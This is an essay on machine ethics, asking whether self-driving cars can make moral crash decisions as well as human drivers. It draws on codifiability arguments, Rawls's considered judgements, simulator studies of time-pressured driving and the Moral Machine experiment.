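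Whether acting well takes judgement depends on what "acting well" means. If the car stays put and shields the fallen cyclist, it has done what she needed, whatever went on inside it. Aristotle observed that people, too, may perform just acts without being just. If acting well means acting as a virtuous person does, the premise that it takes judgement is plausible, but the conclusion is then only that machines can't be virtuous. A manufacturer could accept that and still sell the cars. If acting well means doing the right thing, the premise has to be that nothing without judgement will do it reliably, which testers can check.

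The writers whom Purves and colleagues cite for the premise about codifying also don't all support the same claim. Besides McDowell and Dancy, they include John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross, who believed in moral principles and thought that people need judgement to apply them. The argument therefore has wide support only for the claim that applying a list of principles takes judgement. Mill would hardly have agreed that there are no moral principles to list.

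The argument fails because it uses "code" in two senses. Moral judgement may be uncodifiable in the sense that nobody can state principles that cover every case, but the code a machine follows is a program, which need not state those principles. Engineers could train a network on thousands of encounters with ambulances, and it might learn to stay put in front of the cyclist although no line of its program mentions cyclists or ambulances. To reach their conclusion, Purves and colleagues would also have to show that training can't produce the right responses, and Dreyfus's point about explicit instructions doesn't show that.

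### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have a separate objection, which would apply even to a machine that always chose as a wise person would. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who attacks only legitimate targets but cannot appreciate the moral reasons for sparing anyone else. Many people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers. Purves and colleagues draw on accounts of action in which acting for a reason requires some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act. They think machines have no such attitudes and so can conform to moral reasons but never act on them.

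They accept that other considerations can outweigh this objection, for example if the machines make far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to a moral objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine. Only the first kind chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that sparing civilians would still be a moral improvement. The example may equally lead a reader to doubt that the objection has much weight.

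The objection that a machine can't act for the right reasons has even less weight in traffic. A driver who swerves by reflex isn't acting for the right reasons either, and nobody thinks her swerve is worse for that. Designers, however, can have reasons. If they make the car less likely to endanger a pedestrian because he had no part in creating the danger, they have appreciated the moral point, though before the crash. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, by Hooker and Kim, takes this view of responsibility for the rules and treats the human programmer as the agent. The view works less well when a priority emerges from training and nobody at the company has noticed it, because the car then puts some people at greater risk without anyone having a reason for it.

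*Why machines cannot be moral* takes a related objection from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, that ethical dilemmas are problems for particular people and the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A driver who kills a pedestrian has to live with having done so, while a self-driving car has no life in which the death could matter. This seems true, and it may be a reason not to take moral advice from a machine, but it doesn't help anyone decide which way the car should steer.

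### Principles that machines can use

Some researchers have tried to program principles that can conflict with each other. Ross held that people have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, each of which can give way to a more important one. He offered no formula for deciding between them and relied on the judgement of thoughtful people. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson wrote software meant to learn a formula from such judgements.

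Hooker and Kim use one of the Andersons' examples. A patient refuses to take medication that would make her a little more comfortable, and a machine has to decide whether to notify an overseer. The software scores each option on three duties.

| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Ethicists judged that the machine should not notify. From this and similar verdicts, the software inferred a principle: challenge the patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and there is either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. Nobody had written the principle down beforehand, but people can read it and argue with it.

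Hooker and Kim object that the method reproduces the faults in the ethicists' intuitions and can't help when ethicists disagree. They also think it handles autonomy badly. If a company could benefit ten thousand people by sending an innocent manager to prison, and each benefit scored 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to score −10,001 for the software to reject the plan. If only one person benefited, −2 would be enough. The software could avoid the problem by ranking autonomy above benefit instead of adding the two, but a strict ranking would protect even someone's trivial choice, however much that harmed others.

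Their own proposal is to test the reasons for an action by asking whether everyone could act on them. If $C$ stands for an agent's reasons and $A$ for the action, agent $a$ may act only if

$$\Diamond P\big(C(a) \wedge A(a) \wedge \forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow A(x))\big)$$

Here $P$ means that something is physically possible, and $\Diamond$ means that the agent can rationally believe it. In words, the agent must be able to rationally believe that the action would still be possible, for the same reasons, if everyone with those reasons did the same. An ambulance driver who turns on the siren because he is late for an appointment fails the test. If every ambulance driver did so whenever being on time mattered, the city would crack down, and he couldn't expect to get away with it.

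A narrower plan, to use the siren only when late for an appointment with one's boss in heavy traffic, would pass the test because few drivers would ever be in that position. Hooker and Kim exclude it by requiring the most general description of the plan that fits the agent's actual reasoning. That requirement is sensible, but somebody has to judge which description fits, so even an exact formula can depend on judgement for its inputs.

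McKeever and Ridge defend principles more generally, arguing that people could not become good at judging new cases unless morality had a pattern, with a finite number of considerations and a finite number of conditions that determine when each one counts. Critics reply that people know a great deal in other areas without principles, and that even a wise person may fail in completely new circumstances. Designers can work with either view, since both allow useful defaults with exceptions.

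People often interpret their duties in their own favour without realising it. Adopting a principle before their interests are at stake can help prevent this, an advantage that particularists tend to underrate. Dancy's remedy is to look at the case again, as hard as one can. A driver with a second left has no time to do so, and designers have plenty of time but don't have the actual case in front of them. There is also some evidence for rules from outside ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that rules do better than expert judgement in much of the research comparing the two. That research doesn't measure moral wisdom, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that flexible judgement is more accurate.

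### Sensitivity learned from cases

McDowell's description of moral teaching sounds like machine learning. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and explains a little about why, and the pupil goes on to new cases without being given a universal formula. If people can acquire moral sensitivity this way, a trained network might acquire something similar.

Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a trained system could reach "nice teenager level morality". It would respond well in familiar situations but lack the practical wisdom to settle conflicts between values, such as honesty and kindness. They argue that it can act only on probabilities learned from its training examples or on rules its makers supply, and that no rule covers every situation except "do what the wise person would do". One of their examples is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained in 2022 to follow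 19 rules, with no way to resolve conflicts between them.

Later language models can discuss at length which of two values should give way in a particular case, whether or not they do so wisely, so Sparrow's limitation doesn't show a general limit on what such systems can do. And if a trained system doesn't need a rule, it doesn't matter that the only complete rule is an empty one.

McDowell's own account suggests a better reason for doubt. He thinks the pupil succeeds because pupil and teacher share a human nature and a way of life. A network shares neither, so it could handle a thousand ambulances correctly and then do something bizarre at the next one, like the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 when told to add 2. More varied tests would reduce this danger but not rule it out.

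Even so, the machine may only have to do better than the person it replaces. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that autonomous weapons should be held to the standard of performing better than the average human soldier. An American army survey from the Iraq War suggests that this standard may not be very high. For a car, the comparison is with a frightened driver rather than Aristotle's wise man. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out decisions, but say they would still make moral mistakes.

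Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers respond badly in 200 out of 1,000 emergencies, nearly always because they notice too late or freeze. Self-driving cars respond badly in 50, but in 30 of those, any thoughtful person with time to think would have known better. The self-driving cars are clearly preferable overall. Their makers are still responsible for those 30 failures, and if they could have prevented them with reasonable effort, they can't use the human drivers' 200 as an excuse.

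### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Passamonti's *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) applies this mathematical limit to machines that infer moral principles from data. Such a machine has to work out whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether the action is consistent with the machine's existing commitments.

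Passamonti considers a military drone that is on its way to bomb an airbase when civilians suddenly gather there, so it has to reconsider. It is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. If its calculation never ends, it will carry on and strike without having decided to. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision, and argues that Turing's result makes such a machine impossible. Since a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in the time available, the drone can't be one.

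Turing showed that no checker can tell for every program whether it will stop, but engineers can still prove that a particular program stops, and they can design it to make the proof easy. For example, if a planner scores 1,000 trajectories and takes at most 0.05 milliseconds on each, it finishes within 50 milliseconds. Passamonti relies on the fact that learned moral knowledge is inscrutable, but an ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations on each sensor reading, so it stops on time even if nobody understands its parameters.

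Engineers can add a timer to software that might keep running without reaching an answer, so that the drone aborts the strike or the car brakes if no answer arrives within 80 milliseconds. Passamonti would probably not count this as a moral decision, because the machine would be falling back on something already established. But somebody did decide what should happen when time ran out, which is an ordinary case of codifying a response in advance. Passamonti also assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, even if only to continue. People sometimes freeze, and by the same standard a driver who froze would not be a moral agent either.

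The halting problem is therefore irrelevant to decisions with a deadline and a finite set of options. It would matter for a machine that could write and run its own programs with no time limit, though Passamonti accepts that even then some decisions would be computable. A car is much more likely to stop calculating on time and do the wrong thing than to calculate forever.

### Code that is not a list of rules

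McDowell's anti-codifiability thesis is that people cannot formulate a set of rules that captures good moral judgement. If code need not consist of rules, the thesis doesn't show that machines can't respond well. A neural network's parameters are finite, and engineers can copy them to a disk, but nobody could use them as a principle in an argument or apply them by thinking. If a network responded to an ambulance, a cyclist and a child as a wise driver would, McDowell could still be right that no set of rules captures what made its response good.

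The thesis does limit what designers can delegate to a checklist. Somebody has to choose the training cases, decide which response to each is better, and recognise a bad result in a new test. If lists need judgement, so does this work, and a company can't avoid the need for judgement by replacing rules with training. It may even have moral reasons to keep some crude rules. Other drivers can rely on a car that almost never crosses a solid line, and a few predictable mistakes may be better than a smaller number of unpredictable ones.

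Timing is a harder problem to solve. In Aristotle's account, someone corrects the law after a case has arisen, by asking what the lawgiver would have said if present. A flexible policy may do what its designers would have said, but they aren't there to ask. If the car moves aside and the ambulance hits the cyclist, the designers will probably see at once what they would have wanted, but they can retrain the software only for later cases.

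## What a driver can decide in the last second

Unlike the designers, a driver is present when the truck crosses the line, and she can respond to this particular man on this pavement. This helps only if she can use the second or two she has. She might still decide something in that time, although the accepted view is that a person in a crash has no time to deliberate. That view is plainly true if deliberating means asking whether five lives outweigh one.

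### Reflex, decision and policy

A reflex is a movement that a sight or sound triggers before the person considers any alternative. The driver acts on reflex if she jerks the wheel away from the truck before she has noticed the man on the pavement. A decision is a choice, however quick, between options the person is aware of. She makes one if she sees the man and keeps the wheel straight because of him. A policy is a standing response to a type of situation, which a person adopts beforehand or picks up through practice. She follows one if she keeps the wheel straight because an instructor drilled her never to swerve.

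People can call an outcome bad whatever caused it, but they can call an action right or wrong only if whoever is responsible for it could have responded to a reason against it. That requires a decision or a policy, though not deliberation. A man who shoves a stranger aside to catch a train has acted wrongly even if he never thought about it. But the driver's jerk of the wheel is more like a stumble, unless something she did earlier explains it, such as looking at her phone. Comparing her moral choice with the program's therefore makes sense only if drivers in emergencies make choices at all.

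### Two seconds in a simulator

At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second. If the driver needs one second to notice the truck and get her foot to the brake, she travels those 14 metres before the car begins to slow.

*To Brake or Not to Brake?* describes an experiment in which participants drove a simulated course fast, believing that the researchers were timing the lap. After a sharp bend, they found pedestrians blocking the road and couldn't stop in time or get past. The event lasted 1.81 seconds on average. Only one person steered off the cliff beside the road. The researchers sorted the drivers by whether they had tried to avoid the pedestrians by braking or steering.

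In *Ethical decision making behind the wheel* (Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues, 2020), 32 drivers in a simulator had two seconds to react, in poor visibility. According to *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, some drivers had to hit either five pedestrians or one, and only 43% of them spared the five. The others had five pedestrians on one side and nobody on the other, and 62.5% avoided the group. More than a third of these drivers therefore hit five people when they could have steered into an empty space. Presumably none of them wanted to, so the 43% shouldn't be treated as a measure of moral preference. Eye-tracking showed that drivers short of time glanced less to the left and right of the crosswalk, so some may never have seen the empty side.

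*Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* suggests that some drivers in such experiments turn right by reflex. If the single pedestrian always stands on the right, a researcher can't distinguish that reflex from a wish to save the five.

### What time pressure changes

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, gave participants four seconds to decide in some trials and one second in others. The 105 participants wore headsets and sat at the wheel of a virtual car. Obstacles, including objects, animals and people, emerged from fog, one in each lane, and participants pressed arrow keys to choose which to hit. In some trials, one lane was empty.

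| | Four seconds | One second |
|---|---|---|
| Hit an obstacle when the other lane was empty | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| Lane changes per trial | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Choices the model predicted correctly | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Tendency to stay in lane | Slight | None found |

The model in the table gives each obstacle a single value. Leaving out two small terms for lane position, the probability of sparing obstacle $a$ and hitting obstacle $b$ is

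$$P(\text{spare } a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_a - v_b)}}$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are their values. In the slow trials a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, so the model expects people to spare the boy about 65% of the time. In the fast trials the whole range of values shrank by half. Halving the gap between the boy and the man would lower the figure to 58%. The boy would still come out ahead, but each choice would be closer to a coin toss.

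Slips probably explain most of the drop in the model's accuracy. If participants picked the wrong lane as often when both lanes were occupied as when one was empty, slips alone would have cut accuracy from 91.6% to about 84%. Participants changed lanes more often when they had less time, so they weren't freezing.

In a follow-up, *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019), Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues had 93 people choose between pairs of human obstacles. Cutting the time from about four seconds to 1.2 or 1.6 weakened the preference for sparing the young over the old by roughly a third. The researchers couldn't tell whether people had misidentified the obstacles, pressed the wrong key, or run out of time to weigh one person against another. Pucci and Gagliardi summarise the result as a loss of utilitarianism, which seems too strong because each choice was between one person and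 another.

The same researchers found no systematic difference between a limit of about four seconds and no limit at all. But when participants had unlimited time, they still gave between 72% and 82% of their answers within that limit, so the comparison was a weak test of deliberation.

More time does sometimes change what people choose. Sütfeld and colleagues describe an experiment by Suter and Hertwig in which people who had to answer within eight seconds gave fewer utilitarian answers to the hardest dilemmas than people who had to think for three minutes. In one driving study that Pucci and Gagliardi review, people with five seconds sacrificed themselves for a pedestrian more often than people with thirty. But the driver facing the truck has far less than five seconds. At her timescale, the main effect in these experiments is that people choose less consistently. Her position is worse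 than that of the participants, because they knew that a choice was coming and had only two lanes to pick from.

Sütfeld and colleagues see the loss of consistency as a reason to leave such choices to algorithms. The argument holds as long as the algorithm isn't consistently wrong.

### Whether the car has a choice

An automated car reacts faster than a person, but its tyres limit its braking and steering just as much. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that it could face a dilemma, because a dilemma requires both that a collision is unavoidable and that the car can still control who suffers. If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't control anything. If they are working and the car is going slowly, hitting a wall may only injure the passenger, so the car doesn't have to choose between two deaths. If it is going fast enough to kill the passenger, it may be going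 too fast to steer away from the pedestrian. Himmelreich says only that the two requirements "might" be inconsistent, and doesn't rely on such crashes being rare. Over the long run some will happen, and engineers have to program the cars for them however rare they are.

The weak point in this argument is that control comes in degrees. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, explains why by treating the grip of the tyres as a budget that braking and steering share. A common approximation is

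$$a_{\text{brake}}^2 + a_{\text{steer}}^2 \leq (\mu g)^2$$

where the two accelerations come from braking and steering, $\mu$ measures how well the tyres grip the road, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a car doing 50 km/h on a dry road, with $\mu = 0.8$ and a pedestrian 10 metres ahead. If the car spends all its grip on braking, it hits her at about 22 km/h. If it spends 60% on steering, it has 80% left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles. By the time it draws level with her, it has moved about 1.7 metres sideways and is still doing about 29 km/h. (This ignores the time that the brakes and steering take to respond.)

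So the car may well have enough control to miss her and hit someone standing next to her, which is the kind of choice Himmelreich doubts it would have. But it would hit that person at a higher speed, which is why Davnall thinks it should brake in a straight line. She cites research in which a pedestrian's risk of dying was more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. Swerving also makes a skid or spin more likely, and a spinning car may strike something side-on. By the figures she quotes, a 30 mph impact kills the driver in 3% of frontal collisions and 25% of side collisions.

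To justify a swerve, the car would therefore need good evidence that braking in a straight line would be much worse. Davnall thinks it will rarely have it. Its sensors may detect two people on the pavement and miss a third behind them. A group of children in the road may scatter into the path of the swerve. Even an empty verge may hide a ditch. She concludes that when no other vehicle is involved, braking in a straight line is always the least risky option. "Almost always" would be easier to defend, since much of the argument depends on what sensors can detect, which may improve.

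Davnall accepts that this conclusion does not cover the truck case. If the truck is far enough away and the kerb is low, the car may do better to mount the pavement and then brake. Hard braking would still help at first, because a slower car can turn more sharply and the truck driver gets more room to recover. But the car would still have to decide whether to mount the pavement with a man on it.

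Trolley cases may be useful idealisations, as Keeling argues, but that doesn't show that cars make such choices on the road. Ordinary driving is a better place to look for them. A car overtaking a cyclist has full control and several seconds to decide, and each extra half metre it gives her takes it closer to the oncoming traffic. Krügel and Uhl say every manoeuvre in everyday traffic redistributes risk in this way. Himmelreich also wants more attention to everyday situations, such as pedestrian crossings and left turns. Human drivers have time to decide in these situations too, though they mostly act from habit.

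### What drivers settle beforehand

*Between Real World and Thought Experiment* (Schäffner, 2020) compares, on eleven points, the design of crash algorithms with everyday accidents in manually driven cars and with trolley cases.

| What crash algorithms resemble | Points of comparison |
|---|---|
| Everyday accidents | Variety of choices; freedom to combine manoeuvres |
| Trolley cases | Outsider's perspective; decision ahead of time; unspecified victims |
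| Something between the two | Information; certainty about outcomes; closeness to real events |
| Neither | Collective decision; complexity of responsibility; scale of effects |

In the entry on timing, Schäffner says that the bystander at the switch, like the programmer, chooses in anticipation, but the trolley is already moving, so Nyholm and Smids's view of the bystander seems right. Schäffner describes the driver's response as more a reaction to circumstances than a considered decision. This fits the simulator results but leaves out anything the driver decided before the emergency. The comparison also assumes that engineers program explicit principles. Schäffner notes that if a car learned from recordings of human driving instead, its decisions and those of human drivers would be intertwined. A car that learned from people who brake and hold the wheel straight might learn to do the same.

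Many drivers brake in a straight line in an emergency because they were taught the standard emergency stop, which is to brake as hard as possible without skidding. As Davnall says, this spares the driver from having to work out what to do, though the main reason for it is the physics of tyres. A driver who has practised it has settled in advance that she will hit whatever is in front of her rather than swerve into whoever is beside her, but she has probably never thought of this as a moral policy.

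A driver's habits also determine much of what happens. Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher quoted by North Carolina State University (2025), says that accidents often stem from low-stakes decisions, such as driving five miles an hour over the limit or rolling through a stop sign. A driver who always leaves a long gap to the car ahead gives herself more time to react in an emergency. People can judge her for such habits even if her last movement was a reflex, because she could have thought about them calmly beforehand.

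Training may do less to change the moral choice itself. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which 60 people, some of them fire commanders and paramedics, faced the footbridge case in virtual reality. The professionals were about as likely as lay people to push the man, but their heart rates rose less and they felt less regret afterwards. Nobody had trained them for that choice, so a drill aimed at a specific response might still change it.

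The driver and the program therefore differ in degree. A driver can rely on only a few simple policies in an emergency, and panic may stop her from following them. If she has a moment of control left, she may also notice something that makes her depart from them. A program can apply a far more detailed policy without the risk of panic, but it can't reconsider the policy on the spot. A driver's policies can also be worked out in advance, and the people who devised the emergency stop had as much time to think as any programmer.

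## Whether judgement at the design stage is better judgement

Having more time to think doesn't guarantee better judgement. A team can spend two years on a car's software and still set the weight on a pedestrian's life out of habit or to please buyers. Thoma's point that people can make considered judgements at the programming stage therefore depends on whether designers have what such judgements need besides time.

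### Rawls's conditions

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) wanted to test moral principles against the judgements people already make about particular cases. Many of those judgements are hasty or biased, so he first set out which ones deserve trust. He described a competent judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, keeps an open mind and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He then listed seven conditions a judgement must meet to count as considered. The table applies these conditions to the driver in the truck case and to the people who program a car for it.

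| Rawls's condition | Driver facing the truck | Design team |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is safe from the consequences | No, she may die | Safe from the crash, but not from lawsuits |
| The judge has nothing to gain | No | No, if sales depend on the decision |
| The conflict is real, not hypothetical | Yes | No |
| The judge has looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned | No | Possible for general facts and groups of road users, but not for this pedestrian |
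| The judge feels certain | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Other competent judges agree, at other times too | Unlikely, since rushed drivers choose inconsistently | The team can check |
| The judge isn't consciously applying ethical principles | Yes | Often not |

The driver meets two of the conditions better than the team does. One is that the judge shouldn't be applying principles, but meeting it is no reason to trust her more. Rawls included it because he wanted to use the judgements to test principles, and a judgement derived from a principle can't test that principle fairly.

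Rawls's exclusion of hypothetical cases is a bigger problem for designers, who have only hypothetical cases to judge. He excluded them because he thought people judge best about familiar problems they have had a chance to reflect on, and for the same reason he preferred cases that are fairly easy and likely to come up in ordinary life. The truck case is neither easy nor common, so it wouldn't be the kind he preferred even if it really happened.

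Rawls gave a simpler account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people making a considered judgement have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. They are reasonably well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose. Thought experiments, including trolley cases, are a normal part of the method Rawls built on this account. By Rawls's conditions, the driver clearly lacks the opportunity but the design team has it. Whether the team has the ability and desire is less certain. The encyclopedia adds that a person could have all three and still make a gross mistake with complete confidence.

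### Adjusting principles to cases

Rawls thought that all considered judgements were open to revision, and called even the firmest convictions "provisional fixed points". In the method he called reflective equilibrium, a person compares judgements about cases with general principles and revises whichever seems less credible, until the two agree. In the narrow version, the person only smooths out inconsistencies in their initial judgements. In the wide version, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant knowledge from outside ethics, and may end up with very different views.

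A design team is well placed to work like this. Suppose they start by counting every death the same. In the invented truck case, where braking gives each occupant a 0.4 risk of death and swerving gives the pedestrian a 0.9 risk, the car brakes for two occupants and swerves for three. Someone on the team objects that a vehicle should never run down a bystander to save the people inside it, however many there are. Someone else asks about a bus with forty passengers. For the bus to brake rather than swerve, the pedestrian's death would have to count about 18 times as much as a passenger's. Most of the team may find that too high and the original weight of 1 too low, and keep trying other values and checking the resulting verdicts. They may also conclude that no single weight gives acceptable results, and look for a different kind of rule.

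Anyone can think through a moral decision in advance, but a team that sets weights by hand has to choose a specific number for each, which makes the consequences of a vague principle harder to ignore.

The process may not end in agreement, though. In 1951 Rawls wrote that if a third of competent judges decided a type of case one way, a third the other way and the rest didn't know, none of their judgements would count as considered. In 1971 he was still willing to discard judgements made with hesitation. Thoughtful people may well remain split or hesitant about the truck case. The design team would then have no considered judgement, even after taking all the time it wanted, but the car would still need a response.

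### Makers and their customers

Rawls wanted people making moral judgements to be free of fear and partiality. Programmers who decide in an office how a car should act are free of the fear a driver might feel in the moment, but they are less free of partiality, because they work for a company that has to sell cars.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, summarise an earlier survey of what those customers want. About 76% of participants said they would prefer automated cars to save the most lives in a crash. But when they rated their willingness to buy on a scale up to 100, a car that protected them and their families scored 50, and one that would sacrifice them scored a median of 19. They also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the most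 lives. A manufacturer who reads these figures has a financial reason to favour passengers, and its engineers may come to believe sincerely that passengers ought to come first.

The driver is partial too, since she wants to live, but her partiality affects only one crash and everyone understands it. A company's partiality may be hidden from outsiders in a weight or in the choice of training data.

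In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) name ignorance, confusion and bias among the problems with human moral judgement. They propose a method for building that judgement into software, and use the allocation of donated kidneys as their test case. Calm and time are good remedies for confusion, and research can reduce ignorance, but bias can persist however long people deliberate if they all have the same interest.

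### Judging from a distance

Some philosophers doubt that distance from a situation improves judgement at all. Nassim JafariNaimi, as Nyholm reports, argues that ethical situations are deeply uncertain and that "our place within ethical situations matters greatly". This fits McDowell's comparison of virtue to perception, since people generally have to be present to perceive a situation. It also suggests an argument against algorithms. The car's programmers never examined the crash in which it acts, so nobody has judged whether this particular man should be put in danger.

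That is true, but how much it matters depends on what a judge would gain by being there. Part of the gain is information, much of which the car's sensors also collect, such as where the man is standing and which way he is moving. The rest is the ability to tell which information matters. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. People and the car can share this work. The designers or the training determine which features count, and the car checks for them. This fails when a feature matters but nobody provided for it. If the man is pushing a pram and the software classifies it as a shopping trolley, the car will fail to register a baby that any passer-by would have noticed.

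Unlike a passer-by, a driver has no time to make use of being at the scene. In one simulator experiment, more than a third of the drivers who could have steered into an empty space hit five pedestrians instead.

The objection is more convincing when the machine replaces someone who isn't in a hurry. A nurse whose patient refuses his tablets can ask why, and may learn that they make him sick. A nursebot that applies a principle derived from other patients might never find out. Careful judgement at the design stage may therefore be no better than that of a nurse with fifteen minutes to spare, even though it is much better than that of a driver with one second to react.

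### Forty million answers

The Moral Machine is the best-known attempt to collect moral judgements about crashes before they happen. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, describe it as a "serious game" on a website. Visitors saw drawings of an unavoidable accident with two possible outcomes, depending on whether an automated car swerved or stayed on course, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, the man, woman and boy inside it will die.

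Each session consisted of 13 accidents. The researchers varied nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were in the car or on the road, and whether the car had to swerve. They collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Awad and colleagues reported more than 2.3 million participants.

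For each factor, they worked out how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else in the scenes. For age, this is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

and it came to 0.49. In a straight choice between young and old, that means people spared the young about three times out of four. The preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were also strong. Participants had weaker preferences for people who crossed legally, people of higher status, fit people, women and pedestrians, and for letting the car stay on course.

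The 130 countries with at least 100 participants fell into three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern consists mainly of Latin America, plus France and some territories linked to France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Southern participants also cared less than others about sparing humans over pets, and more about sparing women and fit people.

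Some of these differences correlate with social conditions. Participants in more economically unequal countries tended to favour higher-status characters more strongly. It is hard to believe that an executive's life matters more in an unequal country, so this preference looks like the kind of distortion Rawls's conditions were meant to remove.

### What the answers are worth

The participants had no commercial interest in selling cars, but their cases were hypothetical, they heard from nobody affected, and they could decide each one in seconds. In Nyholm's summary, the philosopher John Harris objected in 2020 that society should settle matters of life and death by slow moral and legal deliberation, not by gut reactions to cartoon-like pictures. Harris also rejects the idea of a machine that condemns particular people to death.

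There is some evidence that quick verdicts about such cases are unreliable. Joshua Greene, a psychologist who studies moral judgement, found that most people object to pushing the large man off the footbridge, but that a majority accept dropping him onto the track through a trapdoor operated by a switch. Few moral theories could explain why the trapdoor makes it better. If people's reactions to trolley cases depend on details like this, their reactions to drawings of cars may too. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that the way a case is presented also affects philosophers, so expertise is no sure protection. Designers might do better to start from more general judgements, such as that people who travel by car shouldn't shift their risks onto pedestrians.

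Programming some of the preferences might also violate human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life and forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of its rights. A country whose cars always hit the older of two people would give its older residents less protection than its younger ones, however many people had chosen that result. In 2017 a German government commission proposed ethical rules for automated driving that prohibit any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable crash. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this clashes with the strong preference for sparing the young. The commission did put human life before animal life, and it left open whether cars should sacrifice a few people to save many. A legal ban can't prove that age is morally irrelevant, but human rights law came out of long argument among people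 who had to answer each other's objections, so it has a better claim than a click to express considered judgement.

The cases also left out uncertainty, since the pictures showed exactly who everyone was and every death was certain. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. This makes the results hard for engineers to use. A planner may have to compare a 30% risk to a child with a 60% risk to an elderly man, and nobody on the website answered a question like that. Engineers could calculate an answer from the responses only by assuming that people's concern about a risk is proportional to its size.

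Awad and colleagues themselves say that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as the final word, partly because the participants were self-selected. They defend the project mainly on the grounds that the public has to accept self-driving cars. Even if ethicists agreed on how the cars should crash, they write, the ethicists' work would be "useless" if citizens disagreed and refused to use the cars. Harris calls the Moral Machine research itself useless. If the cars are much safer than human drivers, more people would die if the public refused to use them. That is a good reason to find out what people think, but it isn't much of a reason to believe they are right.

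It is also unclear how much acceptance of driverless cars depends on whom they are programmed to spare in a crash. Waymo has put driverless cars on the road without any worldwide agreement on that question. Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that the project may itself hinder acceptance.

Savulescu and colleagues point out that Harris's preference for careful theory has its own difficulty, because theories disagree. In the switch case, a utilitarian would turn the trolley, some philosophers think turning it is wrong, and a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin to give all six people an even chance. Savulescu and colleagues propose collecting public judgements and then screening them. Researchers would discard answers that change with the wording, ensure that participants understand the cases and have ample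 time, and check that the sample represents the whole population. Policymakers would then compare the remaining judgements with the main ethical theories, giving the public's judgements most weight where the theories conflict. This process would exclude a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however many people held it.

Savulescu and colleagues propose giving more weight to what people do than to what they say, and they mention virtual reality as one way to observe what people do. That seems sensible for decisions people make slowly, but it works badly for crashes. A person's behaviour in the last second before a simulated crash is a poor guide to what she values, and nobody would want a car to copy the drivers who missed the empty space.

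### Imagining not knowing who you are

Researchers have also tried to make the judgements themselves less partial. Rawls proposed the veil of ignorance for this purpose, in which people choose principles without knowing which position in society they will occupy. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, applied it to single dilemmas. Participants first considered a case as if they didn't know which of the people affected they would be, then made an ordinary moral choice.

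Participants who had done the exercise made more utilitarian choices than those who hadn't. The effect appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a choice between donating real money to a more or a less effective charity, and a policy decision about automated cars. Huang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, including that participants were repeating their first answer, thinking in terms of probabilities, or taking other people's perspectives in a general way.

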